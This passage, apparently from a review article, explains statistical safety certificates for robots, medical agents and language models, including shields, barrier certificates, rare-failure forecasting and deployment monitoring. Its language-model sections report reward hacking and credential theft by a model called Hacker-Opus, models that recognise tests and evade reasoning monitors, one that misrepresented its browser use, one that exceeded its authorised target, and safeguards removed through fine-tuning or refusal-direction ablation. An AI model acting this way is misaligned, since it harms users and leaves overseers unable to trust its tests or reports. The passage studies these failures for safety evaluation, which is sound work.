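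The guarantee holds at each update, provided κ is a true limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive κ from limits on how sharply the real system, the model and the controller can respond to changes. But this κ can grow exponentially with the length of a run, so it may be too cautious for long tasks. It also covers only the shift caused by the controller, so the margin may be too small if, for example, the floor becomes slippery between updates.

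### New halls instead of new runs

Suppose the company wants to use the robot in other warehouses and tests it for 1,000 runs in each of three. Even if all 3,000 runs are free of violations, they do not show that the violation probability in a fourth warehouse is at most 0.1%. If 10% of warehouses have a layout in which the robot hits someone in half of its runs, the violation probability for a run in a randomly chosen new warehouse is at least 5%. There is still a 73% chance that none of the three tested warehouses has that layout.

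For a claim about new halls, each tested hall counts as one observation. Even if engineers knew that all three tested halls were safe, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 63% of halls are unsafe. They would need 59 safe halls to lower this limit to 5%. Both limits hold only if the tested halls were chosen at random from those where the robot may work.

Researchers call each such environment a task. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. According to *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), that analysis assumes that the policy's performance on each tested task is known exactly. In practice, engineers must estimate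 it from a limited number of runs.

Schnitzer and colleagues account for both sources of uncertainty. Suppose engineers test n halls and calculate an upper limit on the violation probability in each, with an error chance of β per hall. Let k be the number of halls whose limit is above the permitted level. The theorem bounds the share h of all halls in which the robot exceeds that level. With total error chance δ, h is the solution of

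P(at least K of the other n − k limits are valid) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(at most n − K of n random halls are unsafe, if a share h is unsafe).

The engineers may choose the value of K that gives the lowest h, because dividing by n + 1 accounts for trying every possible value.

With 200 halls, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the lowest possible h is 7.1%, which requires all 200 limits to be low enough. If the engineers knew each hall's violation probability exactly, h would be 2.3%. Showing a limit of 0.1% in one hall with this β takes 9,206 clean runs, so the whole test needs about 1.8 million. With those runs, the engineers could say with 99% confidence that at most 7.1% of halls have a violation probability above 0.1%.

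A limit for a single run in a new hall is simpler, but each hall can contribute only one run. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that several runs in the same hall are not independent draws of a hall and a run. To support a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, engineers would need 2,995 clean runs, each in a different hall.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their certificates on grid worlds, simulated running and walking robots, and a navigation task with changing instructions. The certified safety was always below the safety measured over ten million runs in each environment, and often close to it. The new tasks came from the same distribution as the tested ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave cases where the distribution changes, such as moving from a simulator to a real robot, to future work.

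### Change over time

Conditions can also change gradually. Suppose the robot's violation probability was 0.02% in the first month, 0.04% in the second and 0.06% in the third. Pooling the months gives an average of 0.04%, but a straight-line forecast for the fourth month is 0.08%.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak et al., 2020) uses such forecasts to decide whether to replace a policy. The method forecasts a candidate policy's performance and estimates the uncertainty with a wild bootstrap, which repeats the forecast many times with randomly altered deviations from the trend. The user sets the highest acceptable probability of deploying a worse policy. "Safe" here means no worse than the existing policy, so the method does not limit the violation probability.

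The method assumes that changes are smooth and gradual. If a new conveyor belt opens in the fourth month and forces workers into the robot's aisle, the data from the first three months contain no trend that predicts this change.

### Certificates put to the test

Singh and colleagues tested a certificate for robot models under several shifts. Their system generates candidate actions, picks the best-rated one, and declines to act if a separate network predicts too high a risk. They calibrated the risk threshold to keep the violation rate among executed actions below 5%. When the system could not decline, the rate was 8.6%.

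Even without a shift, the violation rate stayed below 5% in only 86% of random divisions of the data. Some divisions should exceed that limit, because the guarantee holds only on average across them. The calibration rule also limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe, which is weaker than limiting the violation rate among executed decisions. If the robot executes 78% of its decisions, a 5% limit on that share allows 6.4% of the executed ones to be unsafe.

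Singh and colleagues report that these results held under four shifts within the same set of tasks. But one task can have a much higher rate than the average over all tasks. With one threshold for ten tasks, the rate for the ketchup task stayed below 5% in only 71% of the divisions, so a robot that handled more ketchup would often exceed the limit. With a separate threshold for each task, each task's rate stayed below 5% in at least 93% of the divisions.

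Electricity grid operators need to know whether losing any one component would overload the rest. To save time, they use a fast model to rate each possible loss and skip the full calculation for those it rates as safe. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) found that a threshold calibrated on past data and an adaptive threshold both stopped controlling the share of missed overloads as the load on the grid drifted.

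Reweighting would have required the likelihood ratio between current and past conditions, which nobody knew, so the study calibrates on a fresh sample from current conditions. The warehouse robot would likewise need another 2,995 clean runs in the crowded aisles. The new certificate would hold only until conditions change again.

### Eight algorithms and unseen patients

The most detailed measurements of lost safety come from simulated diabetes treatment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb it, and the agent cannot observe these differences directly.

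Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms designed to stay within a cost budget. They trained separate policies for three forms of treatment (type 1 diabetes, and type 2 with and without an insulin pump) and three age groups. Each policy trained on a single patient in one-day episodes. The test used nine other patients for each form of diabetes and lasted seven simulated days.

The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues also calculate a risk index that gives extra weight to dangerously low glucose. They require a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

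| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
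| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All eight algorithms except PCPO met both requirements on the training patients, but none met both on the unseen patients. The seven that had passed lost an average of 10.4 percentage points of time in range, or about two and a half hours a day. CUP had the best results on the training patients but lost more than most, so the training results were a poor guide to the size of the loss.

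The study did not test statistical certificates, and one training patient could not have supported a useful certificate. Even if a policy had done well on all nine unseen patients, engineers could only conclude at 95% confidence that it would fail on at most 28% of such patients. The longer episodes may also account for part of the loss.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a separate mechanism that checks proposed actions at run time. It combines the policy's most probable insulin doses with different meals and predicts the patient's glucose for each combination. The predictor adapts to a new patient by fitting a weighted mixture of learned glucose patterns to that patient's recent data. If the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes the action less likely. If the actual glucose is below 60, it blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates.

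The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the shield added on unseen patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

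Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points for type 1 diabetes, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved; the average over all eight is 4.5 points. With the shield, 14 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment met both requirements on average, compared with two without it.

The shield helped PCPO little, because it can only adjust the probabilities the policy assigns to actions. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, glucose also fluctuated more with the shield for three algorithms. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse. It responded to high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

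The shield's theorem about low glucose assumes that the predictor has at most a 1% chance of overestimating a patient's glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at any point in the next two hours. Under that assumption, any action whose predicted glucose stays above 80 mg/dL will keep the real glucose above 70 for those two hours with at least 99% probability. A week contains 84 such periods, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one failure could still be as high as 57%.

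The theorem also does not fully cover the shield as built. The shield only makes flagged actions less likely, so the policy can still take them. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield stops checking predictions because small errors there led to repeated unnecessary corrections. The 1% must also hold for the new patient, which is again an assumption about deployment. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictions wrong.

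## Language models trained to avoid unsafe behaviour

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word), usually drawn at random from a probability distribution. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning to change which answers it gives. A grader, which can be a person or a program, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An unsafe experience is then an answer that the grader penalises, such as instructions for making a poison, or, when the model works as an agent, a penalised action such as deleting files without permission.

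### What a penalty changes

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with probability p and otherwise refuses. In the simplest case, one parameter z = ln(p/(1 − p)) decides between the two. A harmful answer earns −1 and a refusal earns 0. A basic policy-gradient method then changes z only when the model gives the harmful answer, by −α(1 − p), so the average change per attempt is

−α · p · (1 − p).

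As p falls, the model gives fewer harmful answers to learn from, so progress slows, and p never reaches zero. With α = 0.1, lowering p from 50% to 0.1% takes about 10,000 attempts, and lowering it from 50% to 0.01% takes about 100,000.

Training the model to imitate harmful answers undoes this much faster. Each example raises z by α(1 − p), and about 80 examples bring p from 0.1% back to 50%. The knowledge needed for the harmful answer is stored in other parameters, which the penalty did not change.

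Real models have far more parameters, but their refusals can be similarly easy to switch off. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues about the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. Removing this single direction from the model's weights reliably disabled its safeguards. Safety training therefore had not erased the model's ability to give harmful answers, since removing the direction could not have restored a lost ability.

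### Refusals after further training

Companies often fine-tune a released model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purposes. Researchers have known since at least 2024 that this can weaken refusals even when all the examples are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for the cause in 138 fine-tuned models, most of them made from seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

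The study took a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the end of the request, the probe correctly ranked pairs of harmful and harmless requests at least 99.87% of the time in every model, even those that now complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the fine-tuned models that had become at least 10 percentage points more compliant kept less of the original separation than the others made from the same chat model. Unlike the warehouse robot, which lost its low value for the blind corner, these models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but acted on that distinction less.

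How much fine-tuning reduces safety depends on the examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers and rewrote each in four ways that were increasingly likely to trigger a refusal. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the four sets. Fine-tuning on the original instructions barely changed its score on a safety test, from 1.01 to 1.00. Fine-tuning on the rewrites made the model less safe, and the effect was larger for sets it had been more inclined to refuse. The same happens in the toy model, where an example changes z by α(1 − p), which is almost zero for a request the model already answers and close to α for one it nearly always refuses.

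*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning the same Llama model on only ten harmful examples quickly damaged the internal patterns behind its refusals, and more attacks succeeded. The paper argues that ordinary forgetting does not adequately explain this, because the updates actively change the directions that refusals depend on. Its defence therefore preserves those directions during fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes repairing the model afterwards by copying the refusal direction from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned ones. Both defences help a company that wants to keep the refusals, but anyone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals can leave the defences out.

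Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a model can respond safely without refusing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured how often the same fine-tuned models complied with requests and how often their answers were harmful, and found that compliance was generally more common. A drop in refusals may therefore overstate the loss of safety, so a certificate should define a violation as a harmful answer.

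A new version of a commercial model can also stop refusing requests that the previous version refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model with its separate biological classifiers switched off. Under these conditions, GPT-6 Astra had refused requests for help with evading biological screening, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The report does not say why the early variant refused less often, so the cause may not have been forgetting.

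### When training rewards the violation

Training can also reward unsafe behaviour by mistake. For example, a model that writes software might earn a high score by tampering with the tests that check its code. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what else a model learns from it. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 of the company's production training environments that they knew could be cheated in this way. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking.

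A model named Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training and then behaved much worse in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing one of those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack in the cybersecurity simulations, so reward hacking is a likely cause.

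Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests where there was no clear grader and misbehaviour would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research, and report that ordinary alignment tests hardly reveal the problem. A certificate based on such tests could be badly wrong for agent work. Suppose 3,000 conversations without a visible grader produce no violations, which supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the probability of a violation. If 5% of deployment tasks have a visible grader and the model cheats harmfully in half of those, the true probability is at least 2.5%.

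*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found a similar spread without reinforcement learning. After training on examples of relatively harmless cheating, models cheated more in tasks where cheating did serious harm. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the behaviour generalised less widely than in Hacker-Opus.

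### Forecasting a million queries from a thousand

A certificate for a released model has to cover a very large number of queries. By the rule of three, 1,000 test queries without a harmful answer would still allow up to 3,000 harmful answers in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such rare failures from small tests.

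Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour, rather than a single safe or unsafe answer. Even a query that nearly always produces a refusal can have a small positive probability. Engineers can calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it.

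Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that very high scores become exponentially rarer. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, gives reasons to expect this. It follows that

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. The method estimates them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

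Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The exponent of ten in these odds has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. According to the formula, every further tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again.

| One query in | Exceeds an elicitation probability of |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
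| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or 6.5% |

Averaged over this whole distribution, a random query has about a 1.3-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none, but a million queries would have about a 74% chance of producing at least one. The forecast of 1.3 harmful answers per million queries is much more useful than an upper limit of 3,000, but it depends on the assumed shape of the tail and has no δ that limits the chance of being wrong.

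Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates in this setting because they give developers false confidence.

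Most of these forecasts concerned one exact sentence for each substance. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword anywhere in them. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but they needed at least 100 answers to each query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the sampling required. *Predicting rare LLM failures* reports that this is 10 to 20 times more efficient than plain sampling.

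Jones and colleagues also forecast unsafe choices by agents. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no tested instructions made the unsafe choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst instructions in deployment was off by 14 percentage points on average. A model may answer such questions differently from how it acts in a real task.

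The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. People who change their requests after each refusal violate this assumption, and so do users who find new applications for a model. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so the results don't show whether the same trend holds for billions of queries.

### When a model can recognise a test

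Test and deployment can also differ because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and otherwise does so with probability h. If it recognises 99% of test episodes and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, the violation probability is 0.01h in the test and 0.95h in deployment. If the test results support an upper limit of 0.1% on the violation probability in the test, h could still be as high as 10%, and the violation probability in deployment as high as 9.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would lower these limits, but the violation probability would still be 95 times as high in deployment as in the test.

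In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how readily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They asked separate copies of the model to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task.

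| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use, built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures what the model can detect when asked, which may be more than it detects unprompted. The detector also relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The 99% in the example is therefore a realistic detection rate for a model that is asked, but the example also assumes the worst case, in which the model always behaves well when it detects a test.

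Test results are harder to interpret for newer models. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects to a similar result from a test in which OpenAI hid a tempting shortcut in the software. Astra never tried to use the shortcut, but in at least half the runs its reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

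The pattern continued in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which discusses the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects test results to become more misleading over time and therefore reads unchanged scores as a sign that safety has declined. The scores alone cannot show whether this is right, because they would look the same if GPT-6.2 Astra were as safe as GPT-6 Astra in every setting.

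### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next response, and a grader checks it for violations. The share of responses with violations is the forecast of the new model's violation rate after release.

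In the earlier example, recognition made deployment 95 times as dangerous as the test. With the measured rates of 5.12% for simulated and 5.38% for real conversations, the factor would be about 1. Such similar rates remove most of the effect of test awareness, provided the model behaves the same way in both kinds of conversation when it does not suspect a test.

The method forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 releases. In the 13 cases where a comparison was possible and the rate changed by at least half between models, it predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while tests with deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, its simulation was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates hardly changed.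 It was better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A small sample cannot explain this gap, because even if the forecast had rested on only two cases in 100,000 responses, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would have been 6.3 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

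Copying the environment is hardest for agents, whose actions depend on files and online services. An unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems, so another model simulates those systems' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI staff. A third model then had to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first it chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs. This rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* now includes OpenAI's forecasts from simulated internal coding work.

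Outside evaluators usually lack such data because real conversations are private. Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Evaluators can still use old conversations to find out roughly which failures are common, although these conversations contain few of the tasks that people now give to agents.

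### What artificial tests can still show

Tests built from ordinary use, like other random tests, can easily miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. A tester who suspects a particular failure can write a prompt that provokes it, even if hardly any user would send that prompt.

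A failure in a recognisable test is also strong evidence, because misbehaviour despite every cue that someone is checking is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% was therefore informative about Sol, however Astra's zero is interpreted. An artificial benchmark also exposed the missing refusals in the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra while OpenAI could still correct them. Ordinary alignment tests barely distinguished Hacker-Opus from a safe model, but simulations based on real security incidents revealed the attacks.

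## Shields, formal proofs and monitoring as further evidence

With test runs alone, the warehouse would need 160 years to show that the robot is unlikely to hit anyone in a million runs. The engineers can also use what they know about the robot, such as how hard it can brake, to rule out some collisions in advance. After release, they can monitor the robot and withdraw the certificate if the assumptions behind it stop holding.

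### How a shield works

A shield checks every action before the robot carries it out. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 m/s² and chooses an action ten times a second. Someone is standing 1.1 metres ahead, and the policy proposes to hold speed. The shield calculates that this would leave the robot 0.9 metres from the person at its next action, and that stopping from there would take 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. It therefore replaces the action with full braking, and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the person.

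The guarantee is proved by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is safe. The shield allows an action only after checking that full braking afterwards would avoid a collision. If the next proposed action fails this check, the robot carries out the braking verified in the previous step. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds even if the policy has lost everything it learned from past collisions. But it requires the shield to block unsafe actions, whereas the diabetes shield of Kwon and colleagues only made them less likely.

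The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s², the shield still makes the same decisions and the robot hits the person at about 0.8 m/s. The model must also account for people's movement, because someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 metres in the second it takes to stop. At a blind corner, the model must include the possibility that someone is there.

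If the reasoning is correct, a collision can happen only in a run where one of these assumptions fails, so the probability of a collision is at most the probability that at least one of them fails. The bound is useful because engineers can count runs with weak braking without anyone getting hurt.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates a complete model from a simulated grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state and removes the unsafe actions from the agent's choices. Most real environments do not come with such a model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one from experience and rebuilds the shield as the model improves, but when it used optimistic estimates, the shield initially treated almost all actions as safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026)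 notes that learned models can support provable safety if their accuracy is formally guaranteed.

### A shield that learns the dynamics

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build a shield for systems whose equations are unknown. They predict each next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. This uncertainty is greater where data are sparse.

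One shielding method starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states that the system never leaves under that controller. For each proposed action, the shield predicts the result of taking it and then following the backup controller for up to N steps. Each prediction is a region that should contain the real state with high probability. The shield allows the action if all the regions lie within the safety limits and the last lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

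If the chance of failure at step t is at most εₜ, the chance of any failure in an episode is at most the sum of these values. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, εₜ was 1 in 10,000 and an episode had 1,000 steps, which guaranteed that at least 90% of episodes would be safe. Limiting the chance of any failure to 0.1% in a warehouse run of 200 steps would require εₜ to be 5 in a million.

The theorem assumes that the backup controller and invariant set are correct, that the system responds smoothly, that the Gaussian process does not underestimate its errors, and that the predictions are close to normally distributed. Even then, the stated guarantee is too strong, because the shield sets the size of each region with a formula for a single variable. In Cart-Pole, which has four state variables, a region meant to miss 1 state in 100,000 would miss about 1 in 900.

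Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, it kept the system safe in every evaluation on all ten. Some violations occurred early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data. In one obstacle course, the shielded agent earned an average return of 22.9. PPO with a weighted safety penalty earned 34.2, but none of its episodes were safe. In a version of Cart-Pole that rewards moving at a target speed, the shielded agent earned 30.7, while CPO earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

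At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield, so a certificate would have to cover the two together. In Hopper, the robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but the learned policy never controlled it because the shield intervened at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends heavily on the backup controller and the size of the invariant set.

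### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate expresses the same kind of reasoning as a single function h of the state. Under a given policy, it must meet three conditions:

- h(s) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h(s) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- If h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s′ that can come next.

The robot starts in a state where h is at least 0, and no step can make h negative. Since h is negative in every unsafe state, the robot never reaches one.

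For a robot at distance d from a stationary person, with speed v and braking rate b, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance left over after full braking. If the robot touches the person while moving, d is 0 and v is positive, so h is negative. During full braking, d and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant. The shield allows any other action only if h will still be at least 0 afterwards.

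The third condition is the hardest to meet. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) tried a hand-made function that met the first two conditions but not necessarily the third. Agents that relied on it committed many violations, probably in part because they entered states that were still safe but had no safe way out.

If chance affects the next state, engineers can bound the risk with a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. If B starts at 0.001, that probability is at most 0.1%, however long the run lasts.

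### Checking every state or a sample

A proof must establish the third condition for every state where h is at least 0, and a continuous system has infinitely many such states. One solution is to check a grid of points and use a limit on how fast the functions can change to cover the states in between. Suppose the condition holds at each grid point with a margin of 0.05, and the margin can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in any state variable. The condition then holds everywhere within 0.025 of each point. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1, the grid needs 20 points per variable, or 400 points for two variables and about 10 trillion for ten. The method needs known dynamics and a valid limit on how fast the functions change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) assumes such limits for the system, the policy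 and the certificate.

Luo and Ma avoid the grid by training a network to represent h while searching for states where the third condition fails. Their agent starts with a safe but useless policy and explores only where h predicts it can stay safe. It had no violations in four small simulated tasks, even during training. The comparison methods, which learn what is unsafe from unsafe runs, needed at least 80 such runs in a simple pendulum task.

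The proof behind this method assumes a model whose predicted range always contains the true next state. Luo and Ma say that how to obtain such a model is an open question, and they use the predictions of several networks as a rough substitute. Their search may also miss a state where the condition fails. They therefore observed zero violations in their experiments but did not prove that none would occur.

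Other methods check only sampled runs. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, run a finished policy N times in a simulator and count the k runs whose cost exceeds a threshold. With an allowed error chance β, their limit on the violation probability is

ε = [k + ln(1/β) + √(ln²(1/β) + 2k · ln(1/β))] / N.

With 10,000 runs, no violations and β = 1 in 100,000, this gives a limit of 0.23%, twice the Clopper-Pearson limit for the same runs. For the better-trained policies in three tasks, the guaranteed probability of a safe run was 99.7%, 82.4% and 98.4%. The threshold allowed a run to spend two time steps in the unsafe region and still count as safe.

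Their method also fits a barrier region to the runs. Because it has no information about which states are unsafe, it drops the condition that h must be negative in those states. In the mountain-car task, the region for the better policy contained 9,433 recorded unsafe states. The region therefore does not separate safe from unsafe states, and the guarantee comes from the number of runs.

Prashant and Easwaran build on this method and state that it needs the sampled runs to be representative of runs in deployment, an assumption they call trivial. The same assumption limits ordinary test counts. With 1,000 runs, their upper limits on the violation probability after further training were 18% for a simulated four-legged robot and 15% for Cart-Pole. Their formula also gives limits that are too low when violations are rare. For a barrier with two parameters and no violations in 1,000 runs, it gives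 0.47%, while the theorem behind it requires about 0.92%.

A race-car simulation by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of sample matters. They checked learned safe sets by simulating two seconds of driving from each of a million random starting states, and certified that at most 1% of each set was unsafe. With one of the networks, the car then crashed in 6 of 100 races. They attribute this to large errors late in the network's training. The certificate does not rule this out, because a race lasts longer than two seconds and can bring the car to the edge of the safe set repeatedly.

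### Monitoring after release

The simplest monitor counts violations. The sequential test can also run in the opposite direction, as an alarm. Suppose a score starts at 1, each clean run multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, each collision multiplies it by 5, and the engineers stop the robot if the score reaches 20. If the violation probability is at most 0.1%, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. If the probability has risen to 0.5%, the alarm takes about 900 runs on average, and the robot hits four or five people in that time. If the probability has only doubled to 0.2%, the score tends to fall and the alarm may never sound, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the probability is still within the 0.1% limit.

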